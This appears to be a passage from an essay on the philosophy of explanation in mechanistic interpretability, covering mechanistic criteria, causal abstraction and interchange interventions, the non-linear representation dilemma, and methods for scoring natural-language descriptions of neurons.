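The final normalisation layer computes the size of the residual stream and divides the stream by it, and the unembedding takes the result as input. Each term in the operation corresponds to a part of the network, but none of those parts is the neuron, which only adds to the size of the residual stream.

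This account has quantitative consequences. Suppose the stream has length L without the neuron, and the neuron writes at right angles to it in a direction that the unembedding ignores. To halve the scores, the neuron has to double the stream's length to 2L, so by Pythagoras's theorem its contribution must have length √3 × L, or about 1.73L. If an experimenter doubles the neuron's activation, the total length becomes √13 × L, or about 3.6L. A top score that was 4 without the neuron and 2 with it should then fall to about 1.1. If the neuron instead subtracted 2 from the top score, doubling its activation would subtract 4 and take the score to 0.

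For the neuron itself to count as a normaliser, its activation would also have to depend on the size of some signal, so its input weights would have to measure that size. But neurons in these models read the residual stream only after a normalisation layer has scaled it to a standard size. The neuron's weights can detect how much of the stream points in a certain direction, but they can't directly measure the size of the whole stream. If the notebook entry means that the neuron responds to that size, no part of the neuron measures it. A narrower claim could still pass, for example that the neuron responds to the combined output of a group of earlier neurons that all write along a direction it reads.

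A network might also approximate division without using a normalisation layer. For example, one neuron could add up the activity of a group to give a total T, and a later SwiGLU neuron could have a gate input of 4 − T/10, so that its gate closes as T rises. The table shows how much of a fixed signal gets through the SwiGLU neuron, and through one that actually divides by 10 + T, relative to the amount at T = 10.

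| Total T | True division | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 80% | 81% |
| 20 | 67% | 62% |
| 50 | 33% | −9% |

A researcher who tested totals between 10 and 20 could reasonably report that the network normalises, but tracing the weights would show that the gate reverses the signal's sign once T passes 40. Craver thinks knowledge of the parts should reveal this kind of breakdown.

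### How interpretability researchers have taken up the standard

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build a similar standard into their definition of the field. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the surrounding software that picks words or calls tools. An ontic explanation cites things that really exist in the network, not convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows a chain from cause to effect without unexplained gaps, in contrast to one that cites a purpose, a general law or a correlation. By this definition, an account of what normalisation is good for lies outside mechanistic interpretability, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim that such accounts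 are useless.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it implies match the network's own, layer by layer. Suppose one researcher thinks the rescaling neuron halves the scores by shrinking the residual stream, and another thinks it does so by lengthening the stream. Both expect halved scores, but only the second is right about the stream. If the neuron had shrunk the whole stream, the final normalisation layer would have undone the change.

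Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe how researchers use a strategy from the life sciences to find such explanations. Researchers break a behaviour into simpler functions, locate the parts that perform them, and then, ideally, rebuild the behaviour from those parts. Kästner and Crook's main example is work by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that respond to curves. The team traced these neurons' inputs back through the early layers and found that simple edge filters feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors. To check that the neurons weren't just recognising a few curved objects, the team showed them artificial curves and found that fill and colour made no difference to their responses.

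The team then set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their account of how the original worked. The handmade circuit responded to images much as the trained one did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one that a false account would probably have failed. The team could also describe the circuit, which has more than 50,000 parameters, in a few English sentences, which shows how much an explanation can leave out. An equivalent test for the rescaling neuron would be to write a new neuron's weights from the account alone and see whether it flattened the probabilities.

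In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza argues that a functional account of a neural network is a mechanism sketch that deliberately omits the hardware. This answers the worry that networks may not be mechanisms at all, since they are mathematical objects that computers usually simulate with matrix operations, while a full mechanistic explanation would describe physical parts without gaps or placeholders. Hardware occasionally matters, for example when a phone is too slow to run a model properly, but it doesn't affect whether a neuron halves the scores. Requiring a complete physical description would also be stricter than 3M, which, as Siegel and Craver point out, doesn't require every detail.

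### A complete list of weights

If an explanation only had to satisfy 3M, artificial networks would already be fully explained. Anyone with a copy of a model can print its weights and the code that runs it. Every variable in the printout corresponds to something in the network, and every step of arithmetic corresponds to a dependence that an experimenter could confirm by changing a value. But reading the printout would reveal almost nothing about how the model works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a paradox of the field that researchers know the lowest level completely and still don't understand the system.

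Mechanists can reply that 3M was never meant to be sufficient. According to Siegel and Craver, it only separates models that restate a phenomenon from models that give some information about its mechanism. Craver had already observed that an ideally complete description would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings". This reply is fair, but it doesn't specify what else an explanation needs.

Their more substantial answer is that an explanation should include only the details that make a difference to the explanandum. Suppose the explanandum is how strongly the rescaling neuron shrinks the scores at a given activation. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, a gated neuron has 12,288 weights, a third of them in its output vector w. Turning w to any other direction that is at right angles to the stream and that the unembedding ignores would shrink the scores by the same amount,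 but changing the length of w would change that amount. So, under the simplifying assumptions above, the only facts about those 4,096 numbers that the explanation needs are the length of w and that its direction meets these two conditions.

An explanation of what a given activation does leaves out the neuron's 8,192 input weights, because they affect only when the neuron fires. If we wanted to explain when it fires, we would need the input weights and not w. The printout is the same for both questions, so it can't be a good answer to either.

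### Which parts count

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have never said what makes something a proper part. The paper's example is a biological neuron's capacity to release neurotransmitter when it receives neurotransmitter. In the textbook account, membrane channels open, sodium rushes in, a wave of electrical change travels along the cell, calcium enters at the far end, and the cell releases its neurotransmitter.

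Franklin-Hall compares this account with three bad ones. One cites a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the arrival of transmitter but has no effect on its release. Another tracks every atom in the cell. The most troublesome divides the neuron into four chunks, each of which changes the state of the next until the last releases transmitter. This description is true and causal, but it explains very little.

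Craver's published tests for real parts don't exclude the quarter-neurons. Scientists can detect a quarter-neuron's properties with several instruments, manipulate it to affect other things, and find it in healthy tissue. Quarter-neurons also pass Craver's test of mutual manipulability, which requires that changing the part can change the behaviour of the whole, and that setting the whole to work can change the part. Mechanists could say that the proper parts are whichever ones scientists use, but Franklin-Hall objects that this describes scientific practice without explaining what makes it good.

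The same problem can arise in a transformer, for example if a 32-layer model is divided into four blocks of eight layers. Ablating a block changes the model's output, and changing the text changes the output of every block. The explanation "The fourth block changes state and the scores halve" would therefore pass the test of mutual manipulability but be no more informative than the notebook entry.

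Requiring parts to make a difference deals with some of these cases. The cell would still release its transmitter if the membrane stopped vibrating and nothing else were disturbed, so the vibration doesn't belong in the explanation. Most atomic details can be left out for the same reason. Franklin-Hall regards difference-making as the mechanists' most promising answer to how much detail to include, though she criticises it in separate work.

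The blocks are harder to exclude. Most of what happens in the fourth block makes no difference to the halving, but someone could cite only "whatever property of the fourth block halves the scores". To rule that out, mechanists would need an account of which parts and which properties are legitimate, and Franklin-Hall points out that they haven't supplied one. Siegel and Craver acknowledge that philosophers are still debating what makes a part relevant to the behaviour of a whole. They note that removing a brain region can abolish a memory because the surgery made a neighbouring region swell.

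Williams and colleagues offer interpretability researchers a way to proceed without settling this. They reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, and propose judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given line of research. The four blocks do badly by that standard. Someone who knows only that the fourth block halves the scores can't work out what doubling one neuron's activation will do, whereas the account in terms of the neuron, the normalisation layer and the unembedding can be used to calculate the effect. For a different question, such as how the model represents its uncertainty, attention heads or learned directions might be better units.

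This response seems right for practical purposes, although it makes the choice of parts depend on what researchers want to do. That dependence is compatible with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that explanations cite real things, as long as researchers' aims only select among true descriptions. Researchers can choose to describe the network in terms of neurons, heads or directions, but they can't choose what values these take when the network runs.

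## The view that an explanation is a causal hypothesis that must survive intervention

Researchers can test an explanation of a network by changing a value inside the network and checking whether it responds as the explanation implies. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) build a general theory on such tests in *Causal Abstraction*. A complete list of weights doesn't make a network intelligible, so they look for a simple algorithm that people can follow, and for evidence that it is more than a plausible story. On this view, an algorithm explains a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has an effect that matches the effect of changing the corresponding part of the network.

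### Swapping one partial sum for another

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers. A researcher suspects that it adds the first two, stores the partial sum in a certain group of neurons, and then adds the third. Getting 6 for 1 + 2 + 3 doesn't support this hypothesis, because every correct method gives 6.

To test the idea, the researcher runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and records the group's activations. They then run 1 + 2 + 3 again, but overwrite the group's activations with the recorded ones. If the group stores the first partial sum, it now holds 9 instead of 3. The third number is still 3, so the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12.

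Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Here, 1 + 2 + 3 is the base input and 4 + 5 + 6 is the source input. It is a form of activation patching in which the algorithm determines the exact expected answer in advance.

An answer of 12 would also be consistent with the group storing the sum of the second and third numbers. In that case, the swap would replace 5 with 11, and the network would answer 1 + 11 = 12. A second source input, 4 + 5 + 0, distinguishes the two hypotheses.

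| What the group stores | Answer with source 4 + 5 + 6 | Answer with source 4 + 5 + 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First number plus second | 12 | 12 |
| Second number plus third | 12 | 6 |
| Sum of all three | 15 | 9 |
| First number only | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore try many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of swaps where the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the outputs match on 930 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 93%.

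A network can do its task perfectly and still fail this test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that gives the correct output on all four possible inputs to a small logical task but has an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. Four base inputs, four source inputs and two variables make 32 possible swaps, and the network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them.

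The score also depends on which swaps it includes. In eight of those 32 swaps, the base and source inputs are the same, so the swap changes nothing and the network can't fail. Without them, the accuracy would be 18 out of 24, or 75%. As *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out, the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to test.

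### The condition in full

Geiger and colleagues treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models. Each consists of variables and a rule for computing every variable from the others. An alignment gives each variable in the algorithm its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and a function that translates the group's activations into a value of that variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every change i that the alignment covers:

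τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, ω(i) is the change to the algorithm that corresponds to i, and τ translates the state of the whole network into values of the algorithm's variables. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

The alignment is an important part of the claim. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable.

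An algorithm can satisfy the condition while leaving out most of the network. It can ignore some of the network's variables, merge several into one, and treat many activation patterns as the same value. In the adder, a group of hundreds of activations could count as one partial sum. But if 1 + 2 and 4 + 5 produced identical activations in that group, no function could translate them into both 3 and 9, and the hypothesis would fail.

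For very small tasks, researchers can check every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. Three possible shapes give 81 inputs and 6,561 combinations of a base and a source. Swapping both of the algorithm's intermediate variables at once, each from its own source, gives 531,441 combinations. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this, so researchers have to estimate its score from a sample.

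Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a related test called causal scrubbing in 2022, shortly before this general theory. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes it as testing hypotheses with resampling interventions that preserve behaviour. The experimenter replaces an internal value with its value from another input, chosen so that the replacement should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. For the adder, the experimenter could run 1 + 2 + 3 with the group's activations from 0 + 3 + 9, because the first partial sum is 3 in both. Any answer other than 6 would count against the hypothesis. A group that the network ignores would also pass this check, so the experimenter also needs swaps that should change the answer.

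### Present, relevant, or playing a particular role

Hu and colleagues separate three claims that researchers often conflate: that a component contains some information, that it matters causally, and that it plays a particular role. In the adder, each claim needs different evidence. If a researcher can train a simple model, called a probe, to read the number 3 from the group's activations on 1 + 2 + 3, the group contains the partial sum. If ablating the group makes the network's answers wrong, the group matters causally. Neither result shows that the network uses the group to store the first partial sum, which is the claim the swaps test.

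Information can be present in a system without being useful to it. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. Language models also encode linguistic properties that they don't need for their training task, so a successful probe could be detecting something that no later layer uses.

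The difference between a component that matters and one that plays a particular role is harder to see, because the evidence for both comes from interventions. In zebra finches, for example, suddenly silencing one of the brain regions involved in song disrupts singing at once, but birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream of the region. The silencing experiment alone might have suggested that the region generates the song.

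In the finches, an intervention made a component look more essential than it was. Ablating an attention head can have the opposite effect when later layers compensate for the loss. Suppose a head adds 2 points to the correct word's score and later layers restore 1.5 points after it is ablated. The experimenter sees a loss of only 0.5 points and might conclude that the head does very little.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes a component's necessity from its sufficiency. Researchers test necessity by ablating the component, and sufficiency by patching in its value from a run that contains the relevant information and checking whether the behaviour appears. A component could pass both of these tests of relevance without researchers knowing how it works.

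Hu and colleagues add that even a correct list of roles doesn't show how the components depend on one another. They cite an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a planned movement. Neurons in both hemispheres were active during the delay. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the delay ended. Apparently, either hemisphere could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on a single hemisphere could have established. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when two attention heads can each take over the other's function.

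The remaining principles in their paper concern the choice of what to study. Researchers should treat their choice of a neuron, a head or a larger group as a hypothesis, and check whether a description at a neighbouring level does better. They should also look for what stays the same across training runs and model sizes. In some studies, the algorithm a circuit carried out was fairly stable while the components that carried it out changed. Hu and colleagues regard this process as a cycle, since after getting a result about one component, a researcher may need to reconsider whether it was the right one to study. They illustrate their argument about method with other people's experiments, so their paper doesn't show that following the principles produces better explanations.

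### What "this component normalises" predicts

The claim that a component matters predicts only that some change to it will affect the output, while the claim that it normalises predicts much more once someone writes it as an algorithm. Suppose the hypothesis is that the component holds the combined size of two signals and that the network divides both by it. If the signals are 6 and 8, their combined size is √(6² + 8²) = 10, and the outputs are 0.6 and 0.8.

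A rival hypothesis is that the component multiplies both signals, whatever their size, by 0.1 whenever the text contains a question mark. For such text, both hypotheses fit the original outputs and imply that the component matters, but they predict different results under some interventions.

| Change, in a text with a question mark | Outputs if the component normalises | Outputs if it applies a fixed factor |
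|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Double both signals | 0.6 and 0.8 | 1.2 and 1.6 |
| Double both signals but hold the component at its old value | 1.2 and 1.6 | 1.2 and 1.6 |
| Copy in the component's value from another question whose signals are 30 and 40 | 0.12 and 0.16 | 0.6 and 0.8 |

An especially informative test is to double the signals both with the component free to respond and with it held fixed. A normaliser cancels the doubling, so if this component is responsible, the cancellation should disappear when the experimenter holds it fixed. If the cancellation continues, something else in the network is doing the normalising.

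The hypothesis also predicts which swaps will have no effect. Suppose one text produces signals of 30 and 40, and another produces signals of 50 and 0. Both pairs have a combined size of 50, so copying in the component's value from either text should give the same outputs, even if one text is about cooking and the other about tax law. If the outputs differ, the component carries information besides size.

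The same method can locate the normaliser in the language model from the notebook entry. If the model uses RMSNorm, doubling the entire residual stream just before the final normalisation layer leaves the scores unchanged, but the scores double if the experimenter also holds that layer's divisor at its old value. Holding the rescaling neuron at its old activation makes no difference, because the neuron has already written to the stream. These results indicate that the layer performs the division, which agrees with the result of tracing the parts.

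### When the translation can be anything

In the adder, a group of neurons stored the partial sum, but real networks often spread a quantity across many neurons that also carry other information. To swap such a quantity, researchers apply an invertible function to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting numbers, and then apply the inverse function to turn the result back into activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses a rotation, which is linear, as the invertible function.

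The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the function to be linear, however, and a non-linear function can be surprisingly powerful. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with two small circuits. Both take two pairs of bits and output 1 if the bits match in both pairs or in neither. One circuit checks each pair separately and compares the results. The other computes whether the first pair matches, separately computes the final answer from all four bits, and copies that answer to the output.

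The copying circuit has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but recoding its two intermediate values creates one. The recoding keeps the result for the first pair and replaces the final answer with 1 if it equals that result and 0 if it doesn't. The new value is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. The recoding is invertible, and it turns the copying circuit into the other one. No rotation could do this, because whether two bits are equal isn't a weighted sum of the bits.

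*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the function can be arbitrarily complex, then under certain assumptions any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. Passing the test is then almost no evidence that the network uses a particular algorithm. The swaps in the theorem use only values that arise from real inputs or from earlier swaps, as they do in practice.

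The adder illustrates how the proof works. Suppose the network never computes 1 + 2, and the layer under study just carries the three numbers forward. A complex enough function can decode the inputs 1, 2 and 3 from the activations, add the first two, and put the sum, 3, in a new coordinate. The experimenter then overwrites this coordinate with 9. The inverse function can map the altered coordinates back to any unused activation pattern that makes the later layers output 12. The network passes the test only because the function contains the algorithm.

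For this to work, each layer has to keep different inputs distinct, and at every layer each possible output must be reachable from some activation pattern. The network also needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps. It must be possible in principle to list the inputs one by one, and the network must perform the task correctly. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for real models but acknowledge that some can fail.

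The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, which can't do the task, but Sutter and colleagues tested these too. They first used a small network that compares two pairs of vectors, a version of the shapes task. With the most complex recoding they tried, the best of five runs on an untrained network had an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

They then tested four Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence names two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. In the main experiments, a non-linear recoding reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes. Even after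 training, the two smallest models couldn't do the task.

Sutter and colleagues trained each recoding on a million swaps, so it could learn to do what the network couldn't. The largest model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex recoding had near-perfect accuracy at every stage, including before the model's training began. The accuracy of a linear recoding rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

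This is a modern form of the problem of the rock that adds 5 and 7. Philosophers had hoped to exclude the rock by requiring that a system's parts affect one another as the algorithm's variables do. Sutter and colleagues show that this requirement excludes very little if the parts can be chosen freely.

### Restricting the translation

The most common reply is to allow only linear functions. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does this, citing Sutter and colleagues' result. A linear function also lets the experimenter compare the size of an edit with the changes that ordinary swaps produce.

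One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this restriction. Let A, B and C each stand for whether a certain pair of vectors matches. A network can compute "(A and B) or (B and C)" by working out the two bracketed parts first, or it can get the same answer from "B and (A or C)", which has different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to represent the first algorithm's intermediate steps in its second layer. With a linear recoding of that layer, the first algorithm scored almost perfectly and the second about 75%. When they trained a network on the second algorithm instead, that algorithm scored almost perfectly and the first about 65%. A non-linear recoding nearly eliminated the difference in both cases.

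So linear functions can identify the right algorithm in a case where researchers know what it is. But if a network stores a variable non-linearly, as some recurrent networks appear to, a linear test may reject a correct explanation. A low score could therefore mean that either the algorithm or the assumption of linear storage is wrong. A high score is not conclusive either, since several algorithms can sometimes fit one network. Sutter and colleagues also found linear recodings that scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even linear recodings can learn part of the answer.

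Another reply is to require the function to work on cases unlike those used to find it. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that which translations to allow is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. The choice of test cases mattered in the Pythia experiments, where recodings of untrained models worked on new sentences if the names were familiar. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the recodings on entirely different names, even a complex one failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear recoding still scored 100%, and the linear one did reasonably well.

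This seems a better reply than requiring linearity alone, because it doesn't assume that the network stores everything in one particular way. It also addresses why the theorem holds: an unrestricted function can memorise the right response to every swap. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues fitted a recoding to an algorithm that copies the first input to an internal variable. The recoding reached over 99% accuracy on its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. A suitable function may exist, as the theorem implies, but be too complicated for a given method to learn.

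Researchers could also report how accuracy changes as the function becomes more complex, instead of choosing one level of complexity. Sutter and colleagues discuss this option but note that researchers who used probes also debated how complex a probe should be and never settled the question. They recommend deciding case by case and using linear functions when there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant information linearly.

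The objection is weaker against a claim about a single neuron. Someone who says that a neuron's activation equals the combined size of two signals has already specified the component and the translation, so there is nothing left to train. If the swaps then give the predicted outputs, a flexible function can't be the reason. The objection is stronger when researchers search a whole layer for a direction or recoding that "normalises", because the search itself can produce the agreement. They then need to test the result on different texts and run the same search on an untrained copy of the network.

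## The view that an explanation must say what information the component handles

Suppose a researcher traces the rescaling neuron's effect through the final normalisation layer, and every intervention has the predicted effect. The researcher can calculate how doubling the neuron's activation will change the scores, but still can't say which texts activate it. The gap is wider for gated neurons, because they all compute the same formula whatever they respond to.

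Many researchers who study individual neurons want an explanation to state what in the text activates the neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. They also want the description to be precise enough that someone who has never seen the neuron's activations could predict them on new text. Researchers can score a description on how well it supports such predictions, and since 2023 they have argued a good deal about how to do so.

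### Describing 307,200 neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated both the writing and the scoring of neuron descriptions in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using GPT-4 to study the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron after reading five 64-token excerpts from the texts that activated it most. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of other texts. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

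Correlation ignores scale. If a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 3 and 6, a prediction of 0, 0, 1 and 2 gets a perfect score. So a description with a high score locates the peaks but may get their size wrong.

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. It also acknowledged that even a high-scoring description could be incomplete. A neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and a description of the texts that activate it would be the same in both cases. The descriptions also did not explain the mechanism behind the activations, so a high-scoring one could still fail on text unlike the text used to produce it.

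### What a description commits itself to

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the best of these descriptions more strictly. They treated a description E as a set of strings, written ⟦E⟧, and required the neuron to activate on those strings and no others. For every test input q:

a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in ⟦E⟧

where a(q) is the neuron's activation on q. A description can fail in two ways, and each has its own measure. Precision is the proportion of the strings fitting the description that activate the neuron. Recall is the proportion of the strings activating the neuron that fit the description.

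Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron. On average, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. One neuron, described with "days of the week", activated in a sentence containing "Wednesday" but not in one containing "Thursday". It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this group, the original score did not predict which descriptions were accurate, as its correlation with a measure combining precision and recall was −0.1.

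A description can do well on the original test but have low precision, because the test may include no texts on which the description is wrong. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Precision is 0.5, since half of what the description covers is wrong. The original test used the five texts that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%, so the faulty description almost always gets a perfect score.

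Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as their descriptions implied. If a set of neurons represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", then replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tried such swaps for numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. So the layers did contain neurons that mattered for these concepts, but the descriptions were a poor way of finding them.

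They found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way. I think this is weaker evidence against the descriptions, because a model might spread information about the year over hundreds of neurons. Each neuron's description could then be correct even though no single neuron can change the prediction.

Some descriptions are hard to test because it is unclear what they predict. For example, it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. More than 30% of the OpenAI descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and "pizza and related food items" might mean Italian food, pizza toppings or both. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, may suit explanations better than English.

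### High scores without reading the description

Researchers have since looked for tests that need less computation. In detection, a judge model reads a description and decides whether a whole passage contains what it describes. EleutherAI, a research group that uses detection on learned directions, calls it an easier task than simulation, which predicts an activation for every token, so smaller models can do it on many more texts. EleutherAI also points out that simulation favours broad descriptions. If a component responds to "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator that marks every "stop" can still correlate highly with the component's real activations.

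In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for learned directions in GPT-2. The software that built the tests usually marked more tokens in passages that didn't activate the component than in those that did. A rule that only counted marks, given the number in the non-activating passages, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 83.8% for language models that read the descriptions.

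Chen also built tests from ordinary stretches of text without such cues, and had a model predict activations from the descriptions. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when the model was given the right description, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among components. The descriptions therefore carried some information, but one needs the shuffled comparison to see it. Chen recommends counting a score as evidence about a description only if, on the same test items, it beats every rule that ignores the description.

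Another control is to describe an untrained network. Chen cites two earlier studies in which directions extracted from random transformers, or chosen at random, scored close to directions extracted from trained transformers. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of what the network learned.

### Descriptions that an agent has tested

Cammarata, who had the idea for the OpenAI project, now says that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In November 2026, Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues reported much better results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. They used AI research agents that ran experiments on a neuron before describing it, whereas GPT-4 had worked from a handful of excerpts in the OpenAI project. They then gave the descriptions to a judge model and tested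 them in several ways.

Given a description, the judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a large improvement on 2023, but random text is an easy comparison because it seldom contains the near misses that would expose an overly broad description, as the "2001" example illustrates. Even with 95% accuracy, most of the passages the judge flags may not activate the neuron if it rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would activate it.

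The simulation test is harder. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, then measured how much of the damage they could undo with activations simulated from the neuron's description. The simulated activations recovered 73% of the restorable damage. For example, if ablation raised the model's error by 10 units and at most 8 could be restored, 73% would be about 5.8. Unlike a correlation, this measure depends on the size of the activations, so a simulation that predicts 1 and 2 where the neuron produces 3 and 6 would not restore the neuron's full effect. The test covers only strong activations, however, which Tigges and colleagues think the model mostly depends on.

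They also used the descriptions to write new texts, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This partly addresses OpenAI's worry about mere correlation, because it shows that a new text written to fit the description can strongly activate the neuron. It doesn't show whether other kinds of text also activate it, and both precision and recall would still need to be checked on near misses.

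testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the work but asks which texts it used. The post proposes trying gibberish, attempts to jailbreak the model, and patterns that the model can only learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests a simple minimum standard: an explanation should be more informative than just reading the prompt. This seems right to me for safety work, where the texts of most interest are often the unusual ones.

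### From topics to computational functions

A neuron that responds to apparently unrelated texts is hard to describe briefly. One option is to describe it with a list of topics, as *NeuronScope* (2026) does. Its AI agents propose broad descriptions, break them into smaller pieces and group the pieces by meaning. They then revise each group's description according to how well it predicts activations.

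Tigges and colleagues instead group a neuron's activations by what the network does with them. A neuron's subcircuit for a given activation consists of the earlier neurons that drive it and the later neurons that use its output. The researchers call the neuron's role in that subcircuit a computational function, and they cluster similar subcircuits into "modes". Suppose a neuron fires on two different topics, a city ("Denver") and a sport (the name of a ski resort). It has one mode if, in both cases, similar earlier neurons drive it and later neurons use its output to make "Colorado" more likely.

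A real Colorado neuron in their study has a rare "Tornado" mode as well, so the method doesn't merge everything. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect.

Grouping by function makes it harder for a loose theme to pass as a description, since subcircuits in the same mode must share causes and effects. It also shifts some of the judgement to deciding how alike two subcircuits must be to count as one mode, and a more lenient threshold would make neurons look simpler. Tigges and colleagues say that under the older approach, whether a neuron seems to have one meaning can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

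### Does "recursive generalization" explain anything?

Cammarata proposes that a motif called recursive generalization accounts for many of the odd combinations, and compares it to a branch putting out smaller branches. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last of these look unrelated without the middle step, but "diy" shares letters with "iy" and a meaning with "do it yourself".

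The name "recursive generalization" classifies a neuron but doesn't explain when it fires after training. A reader given only the name can't tell whether the neuron responds to home repairs or to ships. The name could still explain why training produced a neuron with this mixture of responses, but the superposition hypothesis offers a competing explanation. According to that hypothesis, networks with too few neurons represent unrelated things in the same neuron because those things seldom interfere, so which things share a neuron is close to arbitrary.

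The two accounts imply different results. If recursive generalization is right, copies of the model saved during training should show the neuron responding to "iy" first, then "diy", then the phrase. If the model is trained on text without "diy", the neuron should not come to respond to "do it yourself". The superposition account gives no reason to expect the middle step to matter, and it implies that retraining should produce different pairings.

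Cammarata reports having watched neurons develop during training and found the pattern everywhere so far. Cammarata also trained versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions learned coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated things in a single neuron.

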